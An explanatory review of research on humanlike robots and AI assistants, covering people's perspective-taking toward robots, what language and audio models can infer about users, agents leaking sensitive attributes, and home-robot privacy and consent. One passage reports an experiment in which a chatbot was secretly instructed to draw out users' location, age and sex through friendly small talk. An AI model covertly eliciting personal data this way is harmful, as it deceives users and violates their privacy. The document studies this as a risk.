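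Early results suggested that people took the viewpoint of human figures but not of humanoid robots. Wahn, Berio, Weiss and Newen then found that people did take a robot's viewpoint, whether its head was humanlike or artificial and whether it was switched on or off, according to Zeppelin University's *New Publication in the International Journal of Social Robotics* (2023). The researchers favour the mere-appearance hypothesis, the idea that a humanlike appearance is enough to make people take a robot's viewpoint even if they don't think it can perceive anything.

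Later experiments make it harder to attribute the effect to the human form. In *The influence of robot appearance on visual perspective taking* (2023), Wahn and Berio report that a camera produces the effect, but animal-like features do not. They suggest a camera implies that a person is watching. In *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* (2025), Blech, Lembcke and colleagues compared a photographed person with a robot with a box-shaped body on wheels. In their first experiment, with 120 participants, the interference was stronger for the man (d = 0.43) than for the robot (d = 0.17), but the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 113 participants and a female figure, also found no significant difference.

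Blech and colleagues think the task may not measure social understanding. Anything that points towards one wall, as an arrow does, might draw attention to the dots on that wall and slow the count of the others. If they are right, a robot's face affects the count because it points somewhere, and a box with an obvious front might have the same effect.

#### Removing the eyes

In *Can It See or Just Look?*, a small study in Berlin, Fărăgău, Boudhar and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of eyes from the effect of believing that a robot can see. In their first experiment, 18 people did the dot task with a robot that had visible eyes. When answering for themselves, participants were slower if there were dots behind the robot (p = 0.041). In the second, another 18 saw a robot with no eyes and a red lamp on its chest, and the researchers told them that the lamp meant the robot could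 not see. Dots behind this robot did not significantly slow participants (p = 0.645).

Fărăgău and colleagues conclude that removing the eyes eliminated the effect, but their results don't support this. Participants also knew that the robot without eyes was blind, so either difference could have mattered. Although the slowing was significant in one experiment and not in the other, a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two robots. A third experiment, which told participants that a robot without eyes could see, would have helped separate the two explanations, but only three people took part, so it produced no usable result.

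In *Level 1 Visual Perspective Taking*, Blech and Liepelt instead changed whether participants believed the figure could see, by giving it transparent or opaque goggles. They tested 86 people with a human figure and 86 with a robot. The figure's view interfered with participants' answers about their own view, which showed in error rates but not in response times. The opposite interference, in which a participant's own view disrupts their answer for the figure, appeared only when participants thought the figure could see.

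#### Why the task can't settle the matter

A bigger problem with using the dot task to test the human-limits prediction is that its rules already assume human limits. When participants answer for the robot, the correct answer includes only the dots on the wall it is facing, so they have no way to say that it can also detect the dots behind it. The task can show that people keep track of what is in front of a robot, but those people could still believe it has a camera in the back of its head.

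In *More Than Meets The Eye*, Currie, McDonough and colleagues (2024) suspect that appearance alone matters so much in these experiments because participants see the robots on a screen, without interacting with them or sharing a space with them. Movement can change the result. In *Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot's perspective*, a robot sat across a table from the viewer, and a number between them looked like a 6 to the viewer and a 9 to the robot. More people answered "9" after watching a video in which the robot looked at the number, but a still picture of the same gaze made no significant difference. *Good to see you R2 D2* (2025) reports that humanlike gazing and reaching can make people take the viewpoint of agents that are not human. So for the robot that averts its eyes, the eye movement may matter more than the presence of eyes.

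### Other possible causes

The simplest alternative explanation is that people can't see the sensor. Cha and colleagues give the example of a robot that gains audio-recording sensors without an observer noticing any difference. A LiDAR unit behind a small window would be just as easy to miss on a vacuum cleaner as on a humanoid. If this is the main cause, making the sensor visible should correct the mistake even if the robot keeps its humanlike face.

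Cha and colleagues argue that people may also get their ideas about robots from films and fiction. Fictional robots vary so much in ability that they could lead people to expect too much or too little. A viewer who remembers a film robot that sees through walls might overestimate a G1. If fiction is responsible, people's mistakes should depend on what they have watched.

Lack of experience is harder to separate from form. The participants in the speech study rated their previous contact with robots at an average of 1.66 out of 7. People who know little about a machine may fill the gaps with what they know about people, especially if the machine looks human. If so, the effect of a face should shrink as people get to know the robot. But a machine may not need a human body to prompt this reasoning. Fărăgău and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Thellman and co-authors, on whether people think self-driving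 cars see what human drivers see, as evidence that people attribute awareness to intelligent machines more generally.

Fluent conversation may have a similar effect even without a body. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that for most of human evolution only living, vulnerable beings could hold a conversation, so people respond to fluent replies as signs of a mind even when they know better. The paper does not test this hypothesis, which predicts that people's responses will depend on the signals a system gives and not on what they believe it is. The hypothesis is about why people attribute agency and understanding to a system, and does not claim that they will underestimate its senses.

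One experiment could test several of these explanations. Researchers could take a robot with all-round sensing and give it either a face or a blank casing, with its rear sensor either visible or hidden. Participants would stand behind it and judge whether it could detect them. If the human-limits explanation is right, more people will say it can't detect them when it has a face, even if they can see the rear sensor. If hidden sensors are the whole explanation, the face will make no difference. Adding a question about something the robot can't do, such as reading a sealed letter, would show whether the face also makes people overestimate it.

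### Form and responsibility

In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) use "anthropomorphism" for a user's perception of humanlike qualities in a machine and "anthropomimesis" for a developer's decision, conscious or not, to build them in. They would hold designers responsible when a mistake follows directly from strongly humanlike design, and would place more responsibility on users when it comes from an idiosyncratic perception. They add that a designer may be responsible for the mistakes of people such as children or those with cognitive impairments even if the design is only slightly humanlike.

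The distinction concerns responsibility for humanlike qualities, so it doesn't cover every mistake about a sensor. If a guest misses a rear camera because the maker hid it behind a dark panel, the robot's face may not have contributed to the error. The maker still chose where to put the camera and whether anyone could see it.

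## What can assistants and avatars infer, and do users expect it?

Users of a chatbot or an on-screen avatar may know about every sensor it has. They expect it to receive what they type or say, but they may underestimate how much it can infer from those words about their health, age or home address.

### From a sick-leave email to a health problem

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks ChatGPT to help her write a sick leave request to her manager. She mentions that she has woken up with a fever again and can send a client handoff tonight. She doesn't describe her general health, her job or her relationship with her manager.

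A large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, can infer something about all three in two steps. It first picks out the facts Alice stated: she has a manager, she has a fever, she has had one before, and she is offering to finish some work this evening. It then combines these facts with patterns from the text it was trained on. A recurring fever can be a sign of a longer illness, so Alice may have an ongoing health problem. People who promise to work on the day they call in sick often feel under pressure, so she may too. The word "client" also narrows down her job.

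These conclusions are guesses. Monteiro and colleagues' software assigned 78% confidence to the guess about work pressure, but Alice may just be conscientious, and the fever may have come from last week's flu. More messages would help settle the question. If she had also asked about blood tests in March and prescription charges in May, a long-term illness would be more likely.

A colleague who read the email could make the same guesses, so inferring this much from one message isn't a superhuman capability. But no colleague could read every message Alice has sent in three years and profile her in minutes. The model doesn't need such a profile to draft her email, and somebody has to instruct it to produce one. Most of the accuracy figures below come from researchers who gave models that instruction. Those figures measure what models can infer on request, which may be more than an assistant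 infers in ordinary use.

### Accuracy from text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave the first large demonstration that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. They collected the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to guess eight attributes, including age, income and location. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct, ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for income. In one illustration, a commenter complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

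However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves after reading the same comments, using search engines and the forum names to help. The 85.5% therefore measures GPT-4's agreement with careful human readers, not whether it was more accurate than they were. The models had a clearer advantage in speed and cost. Staab and colleagues estimated that they were 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than people. Removing obvious clues gave limited protection. After a commercial tool deleted every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

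Later results depend heavily on the scoring. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured 71% accuracy for GPT-4o on SynthPAI, a collection of comments by invented people. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used the same model on a filtered part of the collection and reported 87% to 89% for three methods, but it accepted looser matches, such as an age range that contained the right age. Both papers used models well behind the best available by late 2026, so current models may do better.

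Khan and colleagues also tested 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in labels attached to their accounts. These labels are more trustworthy than the answers Staab and colleagues used, though they cover only two attributes. After the researchers removed comments that directly revealed a user's age or sex, their system was right about age for 81% of users and about sex for 88%. The posts it cited as evidence typically made up about 3% of a user's history, so someone who wanted to hide their age would have to find those few posts among hundreds of harmless ones.

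A chatbot can also ask for the clues it needs. Staab and colleagues gave a friendly chatbot hidden instructions to find out each user's location, age and sex. The users were also software, instructed not to reveal the answers. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed these details correctly 59% of the time. The experiment shows that friendly small talk can serve a hidden purpose, but it had no human users or unfriendly chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether friendliness makes people give more away.

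### Photographs

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI models and 268 people with little experience of the task could work out where photographs were taken. The 500 pictures, taken around California for the study, included staged selfies and shots of private homes, with visual clues such as house numbers left in. On their first guess, the models that reason step by step placed about 12% of the pictures within 564 metres of the right location, roughly twice the rate for people.

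This is superhuman compared with an ordinary user, though perhaps not with an expert. Most first guesses were still wrong by more than half a kilometre. The models did worse on pictures of homes than on selfies in public places, and worse still when the only clue was a reflection. Someone who assumes that an assistant can locate any snapshot overestimates it.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports a similar advantage for attributes other than location. Participants tried to infer 12 private attributes of invented people from posts containing pictures and text. AI models were more accurate and much faster. Attributes that people found easy were generally easy for the models too, which suggests that people and models often rely on the same clues.

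### Voice

A voice carries information that a transcript leaves out. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) trained software to classify celebrities from YouTube recordings. The table compares the software's accuracy with that of random guesses weighted by how common each answer is.

| Attribute | Weighted guessing | One recording | Many recordings |
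|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age group | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Only gender was close to certain, and human listeners can usually tell that too. For age, a single recording improved on guessing by just five percentage points, even though there were only three age groups. The profession result is more surprising, but the software may have partly detected where people were speaking, since a recording of an athlete beside a pitch sounds different from one of an actor in a studio. Rahman and colleagues also used nationality as a substitute for accent.

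General-purpose models that accept sound show the same pattern. In *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), nine openly available models averaged 93% for gender, 43% for health status, 26% for income and 15% for education. One of them reached 61% on income but only 8% on social stratum, a closely related attribute, so its income score may not reflect a general ability to judge wealth from a voice.

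Some low scores came from refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio declined every question about a speaker's weight and 94% of those about income, so its scores on those attributes don't show what it could have inferred. Wang, Lin and colleagues also report that models beat guessing by 46%, but that figure uses the best-scoring of thirteen models for each attribute, whereas a user talks to only one assistant.

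Background noise can add clues about a person's habits or work. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that audio models on their own were poor at using these clues, but did better when a language model prompted them with short follow-up questions and checked the answers. However, some of the test recordings came from television dramas and the right answers described the characters, so a system that correctly identifies a surgeon may have recognised how scriptwriters present surgeons.

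### Reading emotions from a face or voice

Vendors advertise avatars that can tell how a user feels, but an avatar has to infer feelings from what it senses. A camera can record facial movements too small or quick for a person to notice, like those in Grossman's example of the robot that detects involuntary reactions. Software can measure how far the corners of a mouth have risen, but that measurement alone doesn't show whether the smile expresses pleasure, politeness or embarrassment.

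Researchers dispute whether faces reveal emotions reliably enough for software to read them. People frown when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating or facing the sun, and many angry people don't frown at all. The reason for a frown may not be visible in the face, so a better camera can't solve this problem. To interpret the frown, the software would need information about the situation and how that person usually behaves.

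Inferring emotion from the voice raises a similar problem. People may speak faster and louder when they are angry, excited or trying to be heard over a running tap. Words can also reveal emotion, so an assistant that hears "I'm furious" can identify anger without analysing the tone. A test of whether an assistant can read emotion from tone has to separate tone from words, for example by having people say the same sentence in different moods.

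High accuracy on such a test can still be misleading. Wang, Yang and colleagues used RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of 24 actors performing eight emotions. The actors meant these emotions to be recognisable, so software that does well on the recordings may do worse with someone who is quietly upset and trying to hide it. The researchers used the recordings as a substitute for personality data, a purpose they suit even less. The same actors perform anger, calm and fear, so recognising an angry clip reveals nothing about the actor's temperament.

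In other tests, the right answer is whatever human observers say they see. These tests measure only how well software agrees with the observers, who may be wrong about the person's feelings. To show a superhuman ability, researchers would have to compare software with people on the same recordings and check both against what the recorded person reported feeling. The voice studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Wang, Lin and colleagues did not test emotion, so their results for gender can't support claims about emotion reading. Until vendors produce a comparison with people, it is safer to treat emotion reading as an advertised feature than as a hidden superhuman capability.

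A humanlike interface may encourage people to expect too much. If an avatar tilts its head and says "You seem upset", a user may believe that it has read their mood correctly. Even a wrong reading could have consequences if the avatar used it to time a sales pitch. The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition at work and in schools.

### Can people predict what a model will infer?

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell what a language model could infer from a piece of text. They showed each of 240 US adults four short comments from SynthPAI. For each comment, participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Only one attribute, the target, was inferable from each comment, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

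Participants had the most trouble with occupation, which only 21% recognised as inferable when it was the target. They did best with location, at 67%. In one comment where occupation was the target, a taxi driver was relaxed about turning 30 and had noticed getting more respect from the people they drove around.

To take both kinds of error into account, Wang, Taft and colleagues calculated a weighted score for each comment:

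score = ½ × (target found + correct rejections ÷ 7)

"Target found" is 1 if the participant rated the target as likely or very likely, and 0 otherwise. A correct rejection is a rating of unlikely or very unlikely for one of the other seven attributes. Someone who finds the target and correctly rejects three of the other attributes gets ½ × (1 + 3/7), or about 0.71.

Participants averaged 0.58. The researchers compare this with 0.40, the score for choosing among the five options at random. Two of the five options count as correct for any attribute, so a random guesser finds the target 40% of the time and rejects 40% of the others. This baseline is easy to beat because the middle option never counts as correct, so someone who avoids it can score 0.50 without reading the comment.

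| Strategy | Target found | Correct rejections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among five options at random | 40% | 2.8 of 7 | 0.40 |
| Rate everything "likely" | 100% | 0 of 7 | 0.50 |
| Rate everything "unlikely" | 0% | 7 of 7 | 0.50 |
| Average participant | 48% | about 4.8 of 7 | 0.58 |

Participants therefore did better than all of these strategies, but only by 0.08 in two of the three cases. The number of correct rejections in the last row follows from the two averages the researchers report, 0.48 for finding the target and 0.58 overall.

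Participants often underestimated what a model could infer, failing to identify the target about half the time. They also failed to reject about a third of the attributes that weren't inferable, because they either overestimated the model or chose the middle option. Underestimation may be more common in everyday use, where people aren't prompted to look for clues as they were in the survey. Participants who used AI chatbots more often did no better than those who used them less.

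#### Rewriting the text

The researchers then revealed the target and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it received the same information. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal details, succeeded with 24% or 12% of the comments in which it detected such details, depending on the setting.

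Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. When rewriting "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!", one person deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA". Another hid the type of degree by replacing "MBA" with "Getting my degree". In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common method and the least successful. Making a detail more general worked much more often.

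The 28% may be too optimistic for ordinary conversations, since these participants knew which attribute to hide. But they had less reason to try hard, because the comments were about invented people.

Survey participants judged comments on a page, with no avatar, voice or persona. The survey shows that people can misjudge a model's inferences even without a humanlike interface. To test whether such an interface makes the mistake worse, researchers would need to show the same comments in a conversation with a friendly character and in a plain form.

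### When people see inferences about themselves

In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 regular ChatGPT users gave their conversation histories to software that generated inferences about their identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. For each of these six categories, the participant chose one inference and the software added the one it identified as most sensitive among the rest. One inference was missing, which left 215 for participants to rate.

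Participants were more often curious than distressed. On five-point scales, they averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for afraid. Their average comfort with an inference was about 4. Several wanted to keep using the software, and one compared it to a journal.

But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants were considerably less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. The 23 that were intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but not surprising. One woman didn't dispute the software's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected it to conclude this from her earlier chats. Fifteen participants raised similar concerns about how the system could have known something.

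Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but one found that the software had mistaken a detail in a job advertisement they had pasted into ChatGPT for a fact about them. A user who assumes that such a profile must be right would overestimate the system, even if they hadn't expected the profile to exist.

The low distress also doesn't mean that participants would accept every use of the inferences. The researchers collected an inference only if the participant chose to share it. When asked about other uses, participants rated their comfort at an average of 3.75 with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it and 2.34 with outside tools that act on a user's behalf using it.

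The study had few participants, who mostly used chatbots every day and rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5, so other people might be more surprised. The inferences also came from the researchers' software and may not match anything OpenAI holds about its users. The study has the advantage of using real conversations with a humanlike interface, but every participant had used the same one, and the inferences appeared in lists and diagrams rather than in a chatbot's replies. The study therefore can't show whether ChatGPT's conversational manner led people to reveal more or to expect fewer inferences.

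### Personal agents with access to accounts

So far Alice's assistant has had only what she typed. Personal agents, on sale since autumn 2026, can connect to a user's email and other accounts and carry out tasks there. Such an agent could combine her sick-leave request with a pharmacy receipt, a calendar entry for a clinic and a worried message from her sister. None of these was written for an AI system to read. The agent can also draw conclusions about her sister, which puts her in much the same position as a bystander.

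Other people can also infer things about a user from the messages an agent sends them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The message never mentions diabetes, but the work contact arranging the trip could easily guess it.

The researchers tested five recent models on 950 combinations of an invented user, a sensitive attribute and a routine task. The models had stored records that pointed to the attribute, such as notes about a health condition, but no task required the model to reveal or act on it. Another language model then read each reply and made three guesses about the user. The researchers subtracted the guesses that would have been right even without the sensitive records.

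When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the attribute, but the reader could still infer it in 25% of cases. The reader could infer it in 16% of cases for Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. Meta's Muse-Spark-1.3 named the attribute in 15% of cases, and the reader inferred it in 37%.

These rates are higher than the risk from a single email, because Huang and colleagues generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. A busy hotel clerk may also miss clues that a language model would catch. But a user who checks the agent's message for the word "diabetes" would find nothing wrong. The agent could have avoided the problem by asking whether the room had a refrigerator, without giving a reason.

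## What happens to privacy and consent?

A traveller with diabetes who tells an agent to book a hotel has agreed to let it send a message. The message may reveal their illness to a work contact, which they probably haven't agreed to. Similarly, people who buy a home robot may agree to have it in the kitchen without knowing what it senses there, and their guests may not have agreed to the robot at all.

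### The consent argument

The argument that hidden capabilities undermine consent has three premises:

1. Agreeing to one kind of observation isn't agreeing to every other kind.
2. A person's consent covers only what they understand, at least in outline, about anything that would affect their decision.
3. Some people don't know what a machine senses or infers about them, and would decide differently if they did.

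People who agree to have a humanlike robot or AI assistant around have not consented to sensing or inference they don't know about.

The first premise is the least controversial. Letting a plumber in to fix the sink doesn't give them permission to read the letters in the bedroom. The second premise needs the words "at least in outline" because nobody understands everything about a robot, and a patient can consent to an operation without knowing what the instruments are called. Someone getting dressed in front of a robot that has averted its eyes needs to know that its camera is still running, but not the camera's resolution.

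The third premise is a factual claim that holds only for some people. It is true of anyone who would have acted differently had they known about the Snackbot's all-round camera, but not of the engineer who installed it. It also doesn't apply to people who overestimate a machine. A guest who thinks a robot with painted eyes is filming, and stays anyway, has agreed to more observation than takes place. They may have avoided a conversation needlessly, but nobody has observed them without their consent.

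It is harder to consent to what a manufacturer can infer from data than to what its devices sense. Windl (2024) cites research in which data from smart home devices revealed how many people lived in a home and when they slept and ate. Someone who agrees to a motion sensor in the hall may not expect it to reveal such things. The manufacturer can't list every possible inference, since later software may make it possible to infer more from old recordings. A person could still agree to limits on how the manufacturer uses the data, or the manufacturer could ask for consent again when the software changes.

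One objection is that people give implied consent by letting a robot in. Kaminski (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, asks whether permission for a robot to be in a space is also permission to record there. Owners presumably know that a robot has to sense its surroundings to move around. But implied consent depends on the capability being well known, so the objection is stronger for a camera on the front of a robot than for a thermal sensor that nobody expects. Kaminski also singles out robots that record more than they need to function, or more than their owners have been told about. Knowing that robots need sensors wouldn't amount to accepting either kind of recording.

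### Boundary management

People usually protect their privacy without anyone asking for their consent. They lower their voices, turn away or close doors, depending on who seems able to see or hear them. Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* that the psychologist Irwin Altman described privacy as this kind of continual adjustment, with people sometimes wanting more contact and sometimes less. Kaminski calls it boundary management, and adds that people also rely on their friends to be discreet and on others to forget.

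Suppose someone takes a phone call about a medical test while a G1 robot is in the room. They might step behind the robot, lower their voice and expect it to forget anything it overhears. But the robot can still detect them there, and it may keep a recording. The caller has no sign that these precautions have failed, so they have no reason to try anything else.

Walls can fail to protect privacy in the same way. *A Robot Is Watching You* (Cardiell, 2021) bases a thought experiment on a real American case in which federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana at home. The agents couldn't see through the walls, but they used a thermal imager from a car outside and found that his garage roof and a side wall were unusually hot.

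People who overestimate a machine take precautions they don't need. Calo warned that technology that seems like a person could reduce people's opportunities for solitude and discourage curiosity. This harm comes from feeling that someone is there, so encryption would not prevent it, and even a robot with no working camera could cause it.

### Three kinds of harm and five principles

Kaminski and colleagues divide the privacy problems of home robots into three types. Data privacy problems concern what happens to information after a robot collects it. For example, a recording of a kitchen quarrel might reach an insurer. Kaminski's earlier essay describes this as a breach of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should stay within the norms of the setting where people revealed it.

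Boundary management problems begin as soon as a robot records someone. A robot might film someone undressing and delete the video a second later, before anyone has watched it. Rueben and colleagues cite a definition of privacy as control over access to oneself and to information about oneself. By that definition, the person has lost some privacy even though nobody saw the video, though some people would say that no harm has been done.

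A robot can cause social or relational problems even if it collects no data. Coggins describes privacy as being offstage, and robots as calling people back onstage. On this view, people at home stop performing for others, and a robot that behaves like company may make them start again. *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had been watching films the night before and wanted to be alone. She said that even having the robot in the same space would be "kind of weird".

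Kaminski and colleagues also propose five design principles. The table applies each one to the robot with the averted eyes.

| Principle | What it could mean for this robot |
|---|---|
| Data minimization | The robot collects only what it needs for its tasks |
| Purpose specifications | The manufacturer states what each kind of data is for |
| Use limitations | The manufacturer doesn't use the data for anything else |
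| Honest anthropomorphism | The robot's eyes turn away only when its cameras stop recording |
| Dynamic feedback and participation | The robot shows people when it is recording and lets them respond |

A manufacturer could follow the first three and still mislead the person getting dressed. For instance, the robot might record only to detect falls, the manual might explain this, and the company might use the video for nothing else. Feedback at the time also matters, because people manage their boundaries from minute to minute and may have read the manual a year ago.

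### An experiment with cameras and robots

A robot could make people either more or less careful. Brookings' *When robots are everywhere what happens to the data they collect* claims that a robot's resemblance to a person or an animal makes people less guarded, but Calo's argument suggests that they will feel watched.

In *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter (2012) observed how 18 people aged 69 to 88 from a retirement community behaved in a five-room research house at Indiana University. Six encountered a camera mounted high on a wall, six a stationary robot and six a mobile robot. Both robots used the same low, boxy platform with a webcam on top. An assistant steered the mobile one to follow the participant around.

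The researchers needed participants to have something to hide, without risking their real privacy. They asked each participant to name a possible caregiver, then prepare a surprise birthday party for that person while imagining that the caregiver was monitoring them through the device. Participants phoned a guest, blew up a balloon, hung a banner, accepted a flower delivery and put on a "happy birthday" T-shirt, among other tasks.

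Four of the six people with the camera took steps to protect their privacy, compared with one of the six with each of the robots. Caine and colleagues had expected the mobile robot to prompt the most protective behaviour, because its movements would remind people that it was watching them. Across the groups, people covered the lens, worked in another room, hid the flowers behind their backs, walked backwards and spoke vaguely on the phone.

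The researchers combined the two robot groups and reported a significant difference from the camera group, but the p-value was 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test was also one-sided, counting only differences in which the camera prompts more caution, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives p = 0.107. The result is a reason to doubt that robots make people more careful, but weak evidence that they make people less careful.

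#### Other explanations

Caine and colleagues considered whether people know from experience how to avoid a camera but not a robot. Their interviews gave this idea little support. Participants compared the stationary robot to Skype or a remote television and speaker, and noticed that the mobile robot was following them.

Participants may also have judged correctly that the robots could see less. The camera looked down from near the ceiling, while the robots sat close to the floor. One person in the mobile robot group said that the robot "wasn't at the right place". If that person was right, ignoring the robot wasn't a mistake.

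Others thought the caregiver wouldn't be watching at that moment, and one assumed she would already be on her way over. The researchers cite only people in the robot groups for this explanation. With only six people in each group, a few such assumptions could have produced the whole difference. Some participants, including two with the camera, said it had never occurred to them to hide anything, or that they were just following instructions.

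The experiment compared a wall-mounted camera with a camera on a robot. Neither robot had a face, so the experiment can't show whether a humanlike form makes people less guarded.

In questionnaires, participants' average comfort with having sex with a partner fell by 5 points when they imagined having the camera at home and by 4.7 with the stationary robot, but by only 0.5 with the mobile robot. Caine and colleagues suggest that people thought they could tell the mobile robot to leave. That would get its camera out of the room, but its microphone might still hear them from the hall. Li and colleagues similarly point out that keeping robots out of certain rooms doesn't stop them collecting private information from just outside the door.

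### Household members and guests

A robot's owner may at least have accepted its terms of use, but partners, children, cleaners and dinner guests usually haven't. They also have different opportunities to learn what the robot does, since a partner can watch it for months while a guest may have only one evening.

Manufacturers' documents do little for bystanders. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined English-language privacy policies from major smart home brands. Those that mentioned bystanders usually did so in obscure disclaimers that made the owner responsible for them but gave almost no guidance on what to do. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found a similar lack of consideration across device types. It recommends telling owners during setup that a device may collect data about guests, cohabitants and domestic workers. Both studies covered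 smart home products in general, so policies for humanoid robots may differ.

Relying on owners to protect bystanders' privacy is risky because owners may misunderstand the robot too. Li and colleagues invited 36 people from 15 US households to a laboratory furnished as a living room to design privacy features for a mobile robot called Temi. Some were uncomfortable with a robot collecting data about guests without permission, and suggested unplugging it or asking for consent. One couple said they would tell visitors what the robot could and couldn't do and let them decide. But an owner who doesn't know about a rear sensor would unintentionally leave it out of that description.

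Several participants wanted a "guest mode" that would restrict the robot when visitors came. To switch it on automatically, the robot would have to recognise who didn't live there, and participants suggested voice, face or other biometric recognition. With face recognition, the robot would have to analyse a guest's face to decide not to record them. A manual switch avoids this, but only if the owner remembers to use it.

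Even a fully informed guest may have little choice. A guest who objects to the robot might have to leave the dinner, and a cleaner who objects might lose a day's pay. Some people also can't easily be informed. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), experts questioned whether nursing home patients could give informed consent to data collection when their understanding might be limited. The same paper mentions that domestic abusers could misuse robots at home. If the abuser owns the robot, the owner's consent does not protect anyone else in the home.

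A robot can also reveal information to bystanders. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) examines robot tutors whose criticism of a learner might be heard by others nearby. Robots can reveal things without speaking, too. Rueben and colleagues point out that a robot that has learned a family's daily routine may reveal it to visitors by following it.

### Recordings that reached strangers

People who know that a robot is recording may still be wrong about who can see the recordings. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, February 2026) describes a flaw that exposed live video, microphone audio and maps of homes on thousands of devices. DJI has since issued automatic patches. Outsiders could have watched those households, but that isn't evidence that anyone watched them all.

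In an earlier case, people had agreed to the recording. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that contract workers in Venezuela had posted pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner in private social media groups. The workers' job was to label the pictures for training AI. One picture showed a woman on a toilet. According to iRobot, the people testing the robots had signed agreements to send it video. They knew about the camera, but they could hardly have expected workers to share the pictures on social media.

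These exposures didn't require a humanlike form, since neither vacuum cleaner has a face. Rueben and colleagues cite the hijacking of a more humanlike device, Hello Barbie, a talking doll that sent children's conversations over the internet.

Two articles from October 2026 cover separate privacy risks for robot vacuum cleaners. Corbett (2026), in *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy*, warns about hackers, while Godwin (2026), in *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, advises owners to find out how their device shares data. A security patch can keep hackers out but doesn't affect what a company chooses to share. With 1X's NEO, a stranger's access can be part of the service, which has raised doubts about users' privacy, as Mielnik (2026) notes in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota*, a Polish article about the robot's hands.

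### When people say yes

Many people accept monitoring when they can see a use for it. Participants in a study by Caine and colleagues said they would be slightly more comfortable exercising, dancing or having an argument in a home with a monitoring device. The researchers suggest that because these activities carry some risk, people may like the idea that someone would notice if they fell or became ill.

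In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) found similar willingness among families at a museum workshop. Parents and children considered imaginary scenes with Haru, a small tabletop robot, and decided, for instance, whether to let it remember a girl's favourite biscuits or detect that a boy was confused by his homework. In the six families whose answers the researchers analysed, "yes" outnumbered "no" in every setting, and children said yes more often than their parents. When the researchers repeated each question with an explanation of the sensors involved, the answers did not change significantly.

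This seems to count against the third premise of the consent argument, since learning about the sensors didn't change most decisions. However, the workshop began with a lesson on how robots see, hear, remember and use the internet, so the families already knew a good deal when they first answered. The study also had no uninformed group for comparison, and six families are too few to rule out a modest effect.

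The explanations did matter in some conversations. One mother let her son decide whether Haru could know that a football needed putting away, and he said yes. After they heard how the robot would find this out, she objected to it taking pictures of the room, and he changed his answer to no.

Families also cared about who would receive the information. None of them accepted Haru telling a toy company about a child's wish for a big purple car. In another conversation, a mother asked her daughter whether she wanted the robot to store pictures of her face. The girl said it was okay "if it's my personal one". Her mother agreed after checking that this meant the pictures wouldn't go anywhere else. They had learned that the robot would take pictures, but the assurance that the pictures would stay there came from the daughter. If a real robot sent them to its manufacturer, the family's consent wouldn't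 cover that. Similarly, ChatGPT users accepted most inferences from their chats but were less comfortable with advertisers using them.

People may also accept a feature because they feel the privacy is already gone. One couple in Li and colleagues' study had doubts about a robot recognising their voices, but called the feature acceptable after considering that their phones and smart speakers already did so. Their answer alone doesn't show whether they had reasonably judged that one more device added little risk or had given up on refusing.

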